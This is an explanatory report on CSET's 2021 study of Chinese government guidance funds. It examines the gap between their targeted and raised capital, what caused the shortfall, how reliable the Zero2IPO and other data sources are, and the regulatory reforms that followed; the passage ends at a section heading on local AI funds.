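# CSET's 2021 study of Chinese government guidance funds and the gap between their targeted and raised capital

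## What are guidance funds, and what did CSET set out to learn about them?

In early 2020 China had 1,741 government guidance funds, which together had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion) of their 11 trillion yuan target (about $1.55 trillion). These figures come from *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

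A guidance fund (政府引导基金) is a public-private investment fund that a Chinese government body sets up both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. One fund might back semiconductor firms, another might help startups, and a third might exist mainly to attract factories to a particular city. The term in official texts is now "government investment fund." CSET used "guidance fund" broadly to include venture capital funds, larger industrial funds and public-private partnership funds.

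### How a guidance fund works

A central, provincial or local agency creates a guidance fund and registers a target for how much money it should raise. The agency contributes part of that sum from its own budget, typically 20 to 30 percent, and seeks the rest from other investors. Chinese officials call the outside money "social capital" (社会资本). A translator's note to CSET's English version of a policy document by the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves China's cabinet, defines the term as any funding from outside government budgets, which includes money from state-owned companies and state-run banks. Many commentators read the term more narrowly, as private money.

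The share of social capital in China's national chip fund depends on the definition. According to a 2018 commentary that Luong and colleagues translated, the Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent of the fund in its first phase. Other large holders were an arm of the China Development Bank, the state tobacco company and China Mobile, and no private investor took part. By the official definition, the other 74 percent or so was social capital. The commentary's author, who used the term to mean private capital, complained that the fund had attracted hardly any.

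To attract other investors, the sponsoring government may give up part of its own return or agree to absorb their losses. Its participation also signals that the state supports the industry.

Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, as private equity funds are elsewhere. The general partner makes the investment decisions and runs the fund day to day, while the limited partners supply the money and take the gains or losses. A government agency may set up its own management company to act as general partner, or it may appoint a state-owned investment firm or an outside professional manager. Officials often stay involved either way. Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research company, reported in 2019 that finance or state-asset departments had the final say over investments in 29 percent of guidance funds.

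The general partner can buy stakes in companies directly or put money into other funds (sub-funds) that choose the companies. In *政府投资基金*, a review of the Chinese evidence, Lin and Tang (2026), two economists at Beijing Normal University, report that investing through sub-funds is the older practice, but direct investment is growing because local governments want more control over where companies build their factories. They also report that a parent fund usually may not supply more than 20 to 30 percent of a sub-fund's capital. This cap helps explain why officials can announce such large sums. If the government provides a quarter of the parent fund, and the parent provides a quarter of each sub-fund, one yuan from the budget corresponds to four yuan in the parent and sixteen in the sub-funds, provided that outside investors supply the rest at both levels.

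Many local governments require a sub-fund to invest some multiple of their contribution in their area. Lin and Tang put that multiple at between 0.5 and 2. A manager can meet this condition easily in a rich coastal city, but a poor inland city may not have enough good companies to invest in.

### One fund, four amounts

A guidance fund receives money in stages, so its size can be measured in several ways. For example, a hypothetical city fund might have a *target size* of 10 billion yuan, which is the fundraising goal stated in its registration documents. Investors may not have promised any of that money yet.

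Suppose that the city commits 2.5 billion, and after a year of fundraising a bank and two state-owned companies commit another 4 billion. The fund's *subscribed capital*, the money investors have formally promised, is now 6.5 billion. The fund may have received little of this so far because, according to Lin and Tang, investors usually subscribe first and pay in instalments as the fund finds investments. If the manager has collected 40 percent of the subscribed capital, the fund's *paid-in capital* is 2.6 billion.

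The manager spends 600 million of that 2.6 billion on a stake in a battery maker and places another 1.2 billion in sub-funds. *Invested capital* is therefore 1.8 billion, and the other 800 million is still in the bank. Companies have received less than 1.8 billion, since the sub-funds may take years to spend their share.

A journalist could truthfully report any of the four numbers for this fund, although the largest is more than five times the smallest. The spread does not prove that anything has gone wrong, because a two-year-old fund with a quarter of its target paid in may be on schedule. CSET's word "raised" could in principle describe either the 6.5 billion or the 2.6 billion. Which one it describes depends on how Zero2IPO, which supplied the headline figures, compiled its data.

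In 2025, the General Office of China's State Council advised that managers' fees at new funds should generally depend on paid-in capital or the amount actually invested, so managers have less to gain from setting a high target.

### Boom and slowdown

Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, set up the first guidance fund in 2002 to finance startups. Few other places followed for more than a decade. Luong and colleagues call this period a gradual start, in which central agencies and a handful of local governments experimented while a legal framework took shape. Lin and Tang attribute the slow pace partly to local officials having quicker ways to attract factories. Officials could refund a company's taxes, sell it land cheaply or pay it a subsidy, none of which required them to know anything about investing.

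In 2014 the State Council barred local governments from offering unauthorised tax breaks and subsidies or providing land below its price, and ordered them to review existing deals. Officials still needed jobs and tax revenue, and their promotions still depended on growth. Guidance funds let them keep competing for companies within the new rules. The Ministry of Finance issued regulations for such funds in 2015, and in 2016 alone governments created more than 400, nearly four-fifths of them at the level of the prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) or below.

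It is less certain how much of the boom of 2015 to 2018 the restrictions explain. Lin and Tang consider them the turning point. They find that the provinces whose governments issued the most documents about attracting investment also went furthest in setting up funds. This suggests a link, but both measures are divided by the size of the provincial economy, so a province can score high on both just because its economy is small. Luong and colleagues list the restrictions as one of several causes. They say Beijing was also promoting the funds and publishing plans for strategic technologies, the funds and some of their investors were loosely regulated, and local bureaucrats copied one another.

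Growth in guidance funds fell from 2018. The economy was slowing, regulators had tightened the rules, and many of the new local funds had difficulty investing in young technology companies. Managers reported trouble raising money and finding suitable investments.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

China's central government has since tried to repair the model without abandoning it. In January 2025, the General Office of the State Council issued opinions on government investment funds. In *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, a China Securities Journal article (杨, 2025), He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, attributed the move to funds crowding into the same industries and attracting too little social capital.

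To reduce duplication, the General Office of the State Council ruled that one government should not in principle run several funds for the same industry, and that counties should strictly limit new ones. Finance departments are to time their contributions to a fund's actual investment progress so that money does not sit unused. Evaluators should accept normal investment losses and should not judge a fund on a single project or year, a change meant to help managers who avoid young companies for fear of blame. The General Office also forbade governments to set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, encouraged them to reduce or drop local investment conditions, and told them not to force state-owned companies and banks to contribute.

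More detailed planning rules followed. *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, an overview by 张 and 张 from the rating agency Dagong, dates them to December 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, released them with three ministries on 12 January 2026. They mainly aim to curb the herd behaviour that leaves many provinces with near-identical funds. The text of the rules, 国家发展改革委's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, requires each province to list its priority industries, file the list with the NDRC and revise it no more than once a year. Before a new fund starts, its sponsor must ask planning officials at the same level of government whether the fund's chosen industries fit national policy.

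The NDRC also banned funds from trading derivatives, guaranteeing other parties' debts, or adding to hidden local government debt through loans disguised as equity, in which the fund "buys" shares that the company must later buy back. A new fund must enter a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital, which should in time give officials better data. Companion rules cover evaluation, and Zhu (2026) reported in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* that the results will affect a fund's budget money, its chances of continuing and the assessment of its managers.

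In June 2026 the General Office issued guidelines on private investment funds, an industry of more than 23 trillion yuan that includes many guidance funds. Among other problems, it said that the public bodies behind some government funds were not carrying out their duties as investors. According to the full text in 中金在线's *国办发布关于加强监管防范风险 促进私募投资基金高质量发展的指导意见* (2026), counties and urban districts may now in principle create no new government funds, and any exception needs approval from the government above them. Provinces should in principle allow no new fund of a type they already have, and should push existing similar funds to merge. Whichever government initiates and approves a fund is responsible for it. The General Office divided oversight among the finance ministry, the NDRC, the industry ministries and the securities regulator. Chen Xingwen, a strategist at a Chinese investment firm,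 predicted in 经济参考报's *顶层设计出炉 私募基金监管迎来系统性升级* (2026) that state money would concentrate in fewer, more professional funds.

It is too early to know whether any of this works. The rules show that, five years after CSET's study, the Chinese government regarded duplication, idle money and weak management as unsolved problems.

### What CSET studied and concluded

Ngor Luong, then a research analyst at CSET, wrote the study with Zachary Arnold, a research fellow, and Ben Murphy, the centre's lead translator of Chinese texts on science and technology. Guidance funds had attracted much attention abroad, but the three saw little systematic research in English on how the funds had performed. They wanted to know how the funds raised and spent money, who managed them, and whether the model was likely to succeed.

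Luong and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese-language documents, most of them from November 2014 to November 2020, a period that covers the boom and the start of the slowdown. The documents include regulations, government audits, interviews with fund managers, consultants' reports and blogs. The researchers graded these sources by how closely each reflects the official position, with the People's Daily and the National Audit Office at the top and private research companies at the bottom. They warned that the grade measures authority rather than accuracy, since a state newspaper may present a sanitised picture and a private consultant may be candid and right. A long appendix gives translated excerpts, so readers who don't know Chinese can check many of the claims.

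This kind of evidence is good for identifying what goes wrong and why, because auditors, officials and investors with different interests describe the same faults. It is weaker evidence of how often things go wrong, because CSET did not track a sample of funds, and people seldom write articles about funds that work as intended. CSET's statement that most guidance funds fall short of their ambitions is therefore best read as an informed judgement.

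CSET published a ten-page companion paper in the same month, *Chinese Government Guidance Funds: A Guide for the Perplexed* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021). It presents the same findings, including the headline figures, for readers who did not need the sources.

CSET's overall verdict is mixed, but more favourable than the list of faults would suggest. It found many funds "poorly conceived and implemented" and the model as a whole often inefficient. But it also concluded that the funds were bringing money to new businesses and emerging technologies, that some of the better-run ones were raising and investing large amounts, and that foreign observers should not casually dismiss them. CSET compared the funds with the tools China would otherwise use, such as state ownership or cash grants to favoured companies. The full study calls guidance funds "very likely better" than these tools, while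 the companion paper says "probably".

The evidence comparing guidance funds with direct grants calls for caution. Luong and colleagues relied mainly on the views of Chinese officials and fund insiders, including the head of a fiscal research academy, who said that direct grants tend to produce unspent money and rent-seeking (the pursuit of profit through official favour). The study reports both problems in guidance funds too. The argument for guidance funds is that a professional manager with a stake in the outcome, and investors who expect a return, should choose projects more carefully than an official handing out grants. That argument is weaker where the manager is a civil servant and the investors are state-owned companies under pressure to take part.

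CSET expected the funds to remain central to Chinese development strategy and urged the United States and its allies to keep watching them. To help with this, it drew up a table of signs that the funds are improving or failing, such as whether the gap between fundraising targets and money raised shrinks.

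## How large was the gap between targeted and raised capital, and what caused it?

By early 2020, China's guidance funds had raised 43 percent of their target. The shortfall was 6.24 trillion yuan, more than the funds had raised in total. The 1,741 funds had an average target of 6.3 billion yuan and had raised an average of 2.7 billion.

The 43 percent describes the funds at one point in time and includes young funds that were still raising money, so it is not a failure rate. If every fund filled its target at a steady pace over four years, and governments started new funds at a constant rate, the funds still raising money would be about half full on average at any moment, even though all of them would eventually reach their targets.

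The funds' youth probably does not explain the whole gap, though. Governments created hundreds of funds in 2016, so many were at least three years old by early 2020. A researcher would need the amounts raised by funds founded in each year to tell slow fundraising from failed fundraising, but Luong and colleagues published only totals.

Fund sizes also vary widely around these averages. In 2019, eleven provincial and city funds had targets of 100 billion yuan or more, and their combined targets made up at least a tenth of the national total. If one of these funds raised nothing, the gap would widen by as much as if nearly forty average county funds raised nothing.

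### Targets by level and type of fund

Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020) puts the number of funds in mid-2019 at 1,686. According to Zero2IPO figures translated by Luong and colleagues, 790 belonged to prefectures, with a combined target of 3.15 trillion yuan, and 490 belonged to districts or counties, with a combined target of 1.29 trillion. These local funds made up three-quarters of the number but less than half of the total target, which exceeded 10 trillion yuan.

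The average target was 63.7 billion yuan for national funds, about 10 billion for provincial funds, 4 billion for prefecture funds and 2.6 billion for district and county funds. Beijing later restricted new funds at the county level, which had 29 percent of the funds in 2019 but at most 13 percent of the total target.

Zero2IPO's published breakdown by government level covers only targets, so it cannot show whether cities or ministries missed theirs by more. Figures for both targets and money raised exist for one type of fund, venture capital guidance funds, which are supposed to support young companies. In mid-2019 the 528 funds of this type accounted for 8.0 percent of the total target and 13.8 percent of the money raised, so they had raised about 1.7 times as much of their target as the average fund. The average was then roughly 40 percent, which puts venture capital funds at about 70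 percent and all other funds at a little under 40.

One likely reason is that venture capital funds set easier targets, averaging about 1.5 billion yuan, compared with about 8 billion for other funds. They may also have been older on average, since the earliest guidance funds were meant for startups. Luong and colleagues cite only the 8 percent figure in their main text, as a sign of how little capital went to venture funds. Venture funds' share of the money raised was nearly twice that, though still small given that they made up almost a third of all funds.

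### Why the money did not arrive

Some sponsors could not pay their own share. In 2018, a manager at a fund management company told the China Economic Times, a state-run newspaper, that the company no longer ran guidance funds because many local governments could not come up with the money. It had signed a contract to manage a 10 billion yuan fund, but the government could not afford to go ahead. (CSET's study gives the figure as 10 billion in the main text but 10 million in the appendix.) The China FOF Research Center, a private equity research group, reported in 2019 that local governments needed their budgets to support growth and livelihoods while their hidden debts were growing. A sponsor often supplies only about a quarter of a fund, so each yuan it fails to contribute can reduce the fund's size by four yuan.

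Much of the rest was supposed to come from banks, often through several layers. A bank sold wealth management products to savers and put the proceeds into a second investment product, which bought into the guidance fund. Guo Libo, head of research at the data company ChinaVenture, told Caixin that some local governments had raised money from such "shadow banks" and multiplied their own contribution several times. Some boasted that 20 billion yuan of public spending could bring about 500 billion of investment, or 25 yuan for each yuan from the budget, compared with the usual four or so.

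In April 2018, new asset-management rules cut off much of this money. Zero2IPO warned that the ban on layered products would make fundraising even harder, and Caixin reported that the number of new funds fell rapidly. Targets that officials had registered before the rules would still count towards the targeted total, so part of the 2020 gap may date from a method of financing that regulators had since stopped.

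Zero2IPO found that most potential investors sought short-term returns and were reluctant to commit money for as long as guidance funds required. Yang Li, general manager of a large Beijing science and technology fund with a 15-year life, said in 2019 that investments in technology startups need at least five or six years before anyone can judge the results.

Luong and colleagues attribute part of the boom to officials copying one another. This imitation also helps explain the shortfall, because it raised the total target without adding investors. In 2016 Wu Qing, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, described how provinces responded when the central government named seven strategic industries. Beijing expected each province to choose the ones that suited it, but the provinces went into all seven because each new field meant more money from the centre. Some added local specialities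 as well. Cities and industrial parks did the same. One city in central China had nearly ten guidance funds for strategic emerging industries, and each needed investors, a manager and companies to back.

Nobody quoted in CSET's study estimates the size of any one effect, so it is hard to judge how much each cause contributed to the gap. Outside money was already scarce before the 2018 rules, which suggests that the rules were not the only cause.

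The main evidence for this is a National Audit Office report on 235 government investment funds that 16 provinces had set up by the end of 2016. In CSET's translation, "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital." This could mean that 15 percent of the 235 funds had found outside investors, or that outside investors had supplied 15 percent of the money. The second reading is very probably right, because "funds in place" matches 到位资金, the usual Chinese phrase for money that has arrived. A Xinhua headline in the study's notes uses the same phrase for the 4 trillion yuan that guidance funds had raised by 2019.

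On that reading, the share of capital from outside was far below the 70 to 80 percent that most guidance funds hope for. Suppose a city plans a fund of 100 million yuan and pays its full share of 25 million. If that makes up 85 percent of the money raised, the fund has about 29 million yuan, 71 percent short of its target.

The 15 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Guo's account of governments borrowing many times their own contribution in the same years. But Guo described only "some" local governments, and the auditors may have looked at others. Many of the 235 funds were also new, and a sponsor may pay first to show commitment. Outside investors had another reason to hesitate because the auditors found that government departments had directly appointed the management companies of 122 of the funds.

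### Money that funds raised but did not invest

A fund may raise money and still not spend it. The National Audit Office reported that 14 provinces had raised venture capital funds since 2009 and that 84 percent of the money, 39.8 billion yuan, was still unused at the end of 2014. Four of the provinces had spent nothing. The office's report for 2017 described a later check of 36 venture capital guidance funds in 11 provinces, which found that six had never made an investment.

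The China PPP Fund, set up in March 2016 to finance public-private partnerships, is a much larger case. According to an audit covered by China Banking News, the fund had put 63.9 billion yuan, or 88.7 percent of its paid-in capital, into wealth management products by the end of 2017. Some other guidance funds were raising money from such products at the time.

These cases do not show how much of the 4.76 trillion yuan was idle in 2020. The 14 provinces had raised only about 47 billion yuan before the boom, equal to 1 percent of the later total. The check of 36 funds counted those that had never invested, but did not measure how much the other 30 had left in the bank.

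Sources agree more about why money sat idle than about the amounts involved. Local investment conditions and restrictions to a particular industry left many managers with too few suitable companies. Zero2IPO reported that many regions had set up artificial intelligence funds despite having few companies in the field. Officials also feared losses, and ChinaVenture's researchers said that some funds left money uninvested because they lacked the skill to invest it as safely as governments demanded.

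A fundraising shortfall does little harm to a fund in this position, since the extra capital would have stayed in the bank. In February 2020 the Ministry of Finance told governments to withdraw their contributions from funds that had been idle for a long time or were slow to invest. These withdrawals put public money to better use, but they also reduce the funds' capital, which widens the gap if the targets stay the same.

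### State money counted as outside money

The 4.76 trillion yuan includes money from every kind of investor, and much of the "social capital" in it came from the state. In 2018 auditors in Shandong province examined four provincial funds and found that the government and provincial state-owned companies had supplied 80.52 percent of the capital. They had supplied all of the capital in two of the funds, totaling 6 billion yuan.

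The 80.52 percent figure includes the government's direct contribution, so it overstates the state's share of social capital. If the government contributed a quarter of the total, provincial state companies would have supplied 55.5 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the social capital. The state's share could be higher, because the rest may include money from state companies outside the province. Luong and colleagues call the case typical, but a national share cannot be established from four funds in one province.

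Xu Lin, a former senior development official, said in 2018 that state investors preferred guidance funds to private ones because they could defend any losses as the result of following government policy, whereas they would have to answer for losing money in a private fund. This protection from blame makes it easier for a guidance fund to reach its target, but it also gives investors little reason to question the manager.

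Some private investors also took little risk. A 2016 article in the China Times, a state-supervised newspaper, described governments that guaranteed outside investors a minimum return and made up any shortfall. Such money resembles a loan to the government more than a stake in the fund, but it would still help the fund reach its target.

Guidance funds may also draw in money that would have reached young companies anyway. In a 2014 study, Yang Minli and two colleagues found that new guidance funds reduced the total supply of venture capital in provinces where the industry was already mature. Their result predates the boom and applies only to those provinces. If it still held in 2020, some of the capital raised in the richest places displaced private investment.

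### Well-run funds and signs of improvement

A large fund in Shenzhen is one of the better-run funds that Luong and colleagues describe. Its general manager said in 2019 that it had set up 157 sub-funds in just over two years and that more than 100 were operating. In 2018 its sub-funds invested over 90 billion yuan in 1,723 projects. Shenzhen contributed between 4.89 and 13.33 percent of the capital in three sub-funds of Fortune Venture Capital, an early state-backed investment firm, so other investors supplied the great majority of the money.

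A partner in a Suzhou investment firm told the China Economic Times in 2016 that all the money in its fund came from private investors. Projects generally returned 20 to 40 percent, and the local industrial park had more than 1,000 technology projects to choose from. The city of Weifang avoided idle money by finding a project before it set up a fund. It did this for a local car transmission maker that had developed an eight-speed gearbox but could not afford to mass-produce it. However, 100 million of the 113 million yuan the company received was debt, so the case provides little evidence about whether officials can pick and hold shares.

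These accounts come mainly from people who ran the funds or took money from them. Shenzhen and Suzhou are also among the places where a fund is most likely to find good companies, so their success is little evidence of how the model works in poorer places.

Shenzhen also disclosed its failures, publishing a list in September 2019 of 25 sub-funds it had removed and 12 it had made smaller. Other governments loosened their conditions. Guo reviewed more than 60 local funds and found in 2017 that many required managers to invest 50 percent of the money locally, down from about 70 percent a few years earlier. In 2020 Qingdao cut its local investment requirement from twice the guidance fund's contribution to 1.1 times. It also raised the share that government could supply in some sub-funds from 40 to 50 percent, so they needed less outside money to reach their targets.

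To judge whether such reforms were working, Luong and colleagues proposed tracking the gap between targeted and raised capital and the gap between raised and invested capital. They also suggested watching for more investors without state ties, more money for early-stage companies, returns of more than 1.5 times a fund's contribution, and fewer funds below 1 billion yuan and more above 5 billion.

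The gap between targeted and raised capital is the easiest of these indicators to measure, but it is also among the easiest to misread. It narrows when investors contribute more, but also when a government closes an empty fund or lowers a target, or when a state-owned bank contributes under political pressure. Anyone using this indicator would need to track the amount raised and its source as well as the percentage of the target raised.

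Progress on early-stage investment is also hard to judge, because the available figures cover different groups of funds. In 2018 a state-supervised financial newspaper reported that about 25 percent of guidance fund investments were at the seed or start-up stage. The Changzhou Municipal Government (2022) later published an audit report on Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces. It covers 83 sub-funds that had invested 31.7 billion yuan directly in 570 projects by September 2021. Seed and start-up projects had received 21 percent of that money, which the auditors considered too little. Three sub-funds had also missed a requirement to invest 60 percent within the province, and one had invested only 26 percent there.

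## Where did the figures come from, and do other counts agree?

CSET took both headline figures from Zero2IPO, a private Chinese company that sells investment data, research and consulting, rather than counting the funds itself. Luong and colleagues took the number of funds from 政府引导基金动态 ("Government Guidance Fund Trends"), a tracker on the company's mobile website (endnote 30). For the 11 trillion yuan target and the 4.76 trillion raised, they cite the tracker and a November 2020 Zero2IPO report on guidance fund performance (endnote 31).

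They read Google's temporary cached copy of that report and saved both pages with an archiving service. They do not say which page supplied which amount. The study also misprints the company's Chinese name, 清科, as 情科, which matters to anyone searching for the originals.

Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, also used Zero2IPO's database, which covers investors, deals and companies with public records. They cite an earlier Zero2IPO report that put the 2019 target at around 10 trillion yuan and the money raised at around 4 trillion. CSET's figures for early 2020 are plausible given those for 2019, so CSET probably copied them correctly.

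The accuracy of Zero2IPO's numbers is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues call its database the most comprehensive on the subject, but acknowledge that it may omit some guidance funds and investments and that it lacks some founding dates and investment amounts. Luong and colleagues also considered the funds' transparency limited, and listed better disclosure among the signs of improvement to watch for.

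### The other commercial sources

Luong and colleagues also relied on two reports that Zero2IPO sells online. The October 2019 report supplied the breakdown by level of government, the average targets and several reasons for weak fundraising. The January 2020 report, which covers management, supplied the figures on officials' role in investment decisions, the criticism of how governments evaluate funds, and the share of money in venture capital funds.

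The study uses research on idle money and local investment conditions from ChinaVenture, a rival data and consulting company, and interviews from its website with managers of large funds in Beijing and Shenzhen. The study also uses articles from Chinese Venture, a different company, and misattributes one of them to ChinaVenture in an endnote.

Luong and colleagues drew on the China FOF (fund of funds) Research Center (母基金研究中心) for the slowdown of 2018 and 2019. Its analysts described falling fundraising, local debt and poorly skilled managers. In its *2021中国母基金全景报告* (2022), the centre calls itself a non-profit third party but also reports holding events to match funds with investors. It therefore has an interest in the industry's growth, although the passages CSET quotes are critical. CSET also used a 2018 report by Guotai Junan, a securities firm, mainly to explain how guidance funds are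 structured.

The study's long list of sources makes them look more independent than they are. PE Daily, an investment news site that the study lists separately, belongs to Zero2IPO's parent group. Wei and colleagues' totals also come from Zero2IPO, so their agreement with CSET about the size of the sector is not independent confirmation.

The study gives two conflicting figures for a fund manager's contract, but the discrepancy does not affect the headline totals. The 10 million yuan in the appendix is probably a misprint for 10 billion, since the manager was explaining that a government could not afford the fund.

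### Official status and the definition of a fund

CSET grades its sources by official authority, and Zero2IPO, ChinaVenture, the China FOF Research Center and Guotai Junan all fall into the lowest of three classes, "non-authoritative". The label means unofficial, not unreliable, and Luong and colleagues valued such sources for their data.

CSET's broad definition of a guidance fund affects the totals more. In its narrow sense, the term covers only venture capital funds, which accounted for 8 percent of the total target in Zero2IPO's mid-2019 count. Under that definition, the total target would have been roughly 0.8 trillion yuan instead of more than 10 trillion.

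### Was the money promised or paid?

CSET's word "raised" leaves open whether investors had subscribed the 4.76 trillion yuan or paid it in. The best clue is the Xinhua headline that calls the 4 trillion yuan raised by 2019 money "in place" (到位资金). In their Chinese abstract, Wei and colleagues use almost the same phrase for the capital that fell short of targets.

This wording more likely means paid-in capital, but a company compiling public records may not know how much investors have paid into every fund. Zero2IPO could have entered the subscribed amount where it didn't have the paid-in amount. Only Zero2IPO's own definition of the field in its database can settle the question.

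The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that investors had paid in two-thirds of what they had promised. If the 4.76 trillion is paid-in capital, subscriptions came to 7.14 trillion, which is 3.86 trillion short of the target. If it is subscribed capital, subscriptions were 6.24 trillion short, and the funds had received only about 3.17 trillion. Any ratio below 100 percent has the same kind of effect.

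### Funds that invest in other funds

Some of the money may also be counted twice. Luong and colleagues note that guidance funds can invest in other guidance funds, but they do not say whether Zero2IPO corrected for this.

Suppose a provincial fund and a city fund each have a target of 10 billion yuan, and the provincial fund plans to put 3 billion into the city fund. The targets add up to 20 billion, but that total includes the 3 billion twice, so the two funds need only 17 billion from other sources.

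Double counting can also distort the percentage raised. If the provincial fund has raised its full 10 billion and the city fund has received only the 3 billion from the province, the amounts raised add up to 13 billion, or 65 percent of the combined 20 billion target. Counting the 3 billion only once gives 10 billion raised out of 17 billion, or 59 percent, so in this case double counting overstates fundraising.

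Such overlaps exist. According to Wei and colleagues, the national chip fund has invested in local guidance funds, including one for chips in Shanghai. A central government fund for emerging industries, with a target of 40 billion yuan, invests through sub-funds. One major sub-fund, also called a guidance fund, raised about 18 billion yuan at its founding and has sub-funds of its own. A database that selects funds by name could easily include both layers.

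A more recent case is the national venture capital guidance fund, which China launched in December 2025. It has three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong coast, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) gives the national fund's size as up to 1 trillion yuan, of which the government has supplied 100 billion. Adding the regional funds to the national one risks counting the same money twice.

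The tenfold multiple is also unusually high. Ping An Securities (2024), in *政府引导基金的抉与择*, estimated that parent funds and sub-funds together turn each yuan of budget money into about four.

The usual cap on a parent fund's share of a sub-fund gives a rough limit on the double counting. If every fund in CSET's total had one other guidance fund as an investor, and that investor supplied 30 percent of the fund's target, the total without double counting would be 7.7 trillion yuan instead of 11 trillion. The real overlap is probably much smaller, because many funds have no such investor, although some may have several.

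### What the same database showed for 2021

Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 guidance funds at the end of 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan. Only 480 of them, or 26 percent, had reached their targets. More than 61 percent were still raising money, and the rest fell into other categories, such as newly established or liquidated.

The 26 percent is the share of funds that had reached their targets, while CSET's 43 percent is the share of targeted money that had been raised, so the lower figure does not mean that fundraising had worsened. If all funds had the same target, 26 percent of them had reached it, and the others had raised 23 percent of it on average, the total raised would be 43 percent of the total target.

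Funds in the east and centre of the country reached their targets more often than those in the west and north-east. The share that did so fell from 2012 to 2018 and then began to recover. Wei and colleagues suggest that funds competed for the same private capital during the boom, and that governments later monitored them more closely and shut down some of the weak ones.

CSET also interviewed five people in Beijing, including investment executives. One said that coastal governments could raise up to 70 percent of a fund's target, while governments elsewhere might contribute no more than 10 percent and leave the manager to raise the rest. Another said that leading investment firms had little reason to take part because they could raise money without accepting a local government's conditions. Five interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the regional differences described fit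 the completion rates.

The interviews also suggest that the database contains targets nobody is trying to meet. Local leaders announce large funds to show enthusiasm for national priorities, and most leave their posts after a few years. Their successors would rather start new funds than take responsibility for old ones. A neglected fund can still be listed as raising money, so its full target still counts toward the national total.

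Wei and colleagues counted only 633 funds, or 34 percent, with any investments. They conclude that about two-thirds had invested nothing "despite having raised funds". This probably overstates the problem, because some of those funds may still have been seeking their first investors, and the database may have missed deals made by others. When the National Audit Office checked 36 venture capital guidance funds, it found that only one in six had never invested. That sample was small and covered one type of fund, but auditors can examine accounts that never become public.

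Another disputed figure is the share of money that outside investors had supplied to the 235 funds in the National Audit Office's sample. Wei and colleagues support the reading that it was 15 percent, but they call this private capital, while the audit used the broader term "social capital".

### Rival and later totals

Other published totals differ by several trillion yuan, partly because they measure different things.

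| Origin of the figures | Date | Number of funds | Amount (trillion yuan) | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2IPO, in Luong and colleagues | Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11; 4.76 | Target; raised |
| ChinaVenture, in Lin and Tang | End of 2020 | 1,375 | 2.2 | Fund size, basis unclear |
| Zero2IPO, in Wei and colleagues | End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 | Target |
| Zero2IPO, in 杨 | 2023 | Not given | 12.19 | Target |
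| Unnamed source, in 杨 | Mid-2024 | Over 2,000 | About 4.5 | Under management |
| ChinaVenture, in Lin and Tang | End of 2024 | 1,627 | 3.3 | Fund size, basis unclear |
| Unnamed source, in Lin and Tang | End of 2024 | Over 2,000 | Over 8 | Subscribed |

ChinaVenture counted about four-fifths as many funds as Zero2IPO for 2020, but its total was less than half of what Zero2IPO said funds had raised. Zero2IPO's 366 additional funds could explain the gap only if they had raised an average of about 7 billion yuan each, compared with 2.7 billion for all the funds in its count. More likely, the two companies classify funds or record their size differently.

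ChinaVenture's figures are more useful for tracking change over time because they form a single series. They show 266 funds by the end of 2014 and 1,263 by the end of 2018, but only 364 more over the next six years. The average size rose from 1.6 billion yuan in 2020 to 2.1 billion in 2024. CSET had named larger funds as a sign of improvement, but the series is cumulative and may still include funds that have closed.

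Lin and Tang show the ChinaVenture series in a chart, but their text gives over 2,000 funds and more than 8 trillion yuan for the end of 2024, which is more than the chart shows for that date. They don't name a source for the larger figures or explain the difference. Their own database, built mainly from Zero2IPO's records, contains just over 1,900 funds up to the end of 2025. It includes only funds with a registered legal entity, which may be why its count is lower than the one in their text.

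Lin and Tang took more care with investments than with these national totals. They started with 51,448 investment records covering 31,086 companies, checked the companies against business registers, and kept 24,350 investments linked to government. They counted an investment under their narrow definition if a government fund made it directly or through a sub-fund, and under their broad definition if a government department appeared at any level of the investor's ownership. The database is therefore better for studying where the money went than for measuring how much funds had raised.

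Zero2IPO's totals for targeted capital show no clear trend either. The total fell from 11 trillion yuan in early 2020 to 10.18 trillion in 2021, even though the number of funds rose. It then rose to 12.19 trillion in 2023. Governments may have caused the fall by closing some large funds or cutting their targets, or it may only reflect missing entries in the data that Wei and colleagues used.

These totals cannot show whether the gap between targeted and raised capital has narrowed since CSET's study. The 8 trillion yuan subscribed is 66 percent of Zero2IPO's 2023 target, a large improvement on the earlier 43 percent, but the 4.5 trillion under management is only 37 percent, a decline. Neither is a like-for-like comparison, which would require Zero2IPO's target and raised totals for the same later date, using its 2020 definitions. The recovery in completion rates after 2018 is better evidence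 of improvement, but those data end in 2021 and count funds instead of money.

Official data may eventually provide a better measure. According to 张 and 张, the new rules require both new and existing funds to register, and regulators are to build a monitoring platform for private investment funds that collects data from managers and custodians. Custodians hold the funds' money, so their records could show how much investors have paid in.

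## What does the report say about money for AI?

Luong and colleagues name leadership in artificial intelligence as one goal of guidance funds, but they don't say how much money the funds targeted, raised or invested for AI. The totals of 11 trillion yuan targeted and 4.76 trillion yuan raised cover every kind of guidance fund, including those for biotech, farming, small towns and public infrastructure.

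Luong and colleagues connect the funds with AI policy in an endnote that quotes the State Council's 2017 plan for AI. The State Council called for cooperation between government and social capital to help carry out major AI programmes and turn research into products. The quoted passage contains no sum and no explicit reference to guidance funds.

### Local AI funds and the SenseTime example

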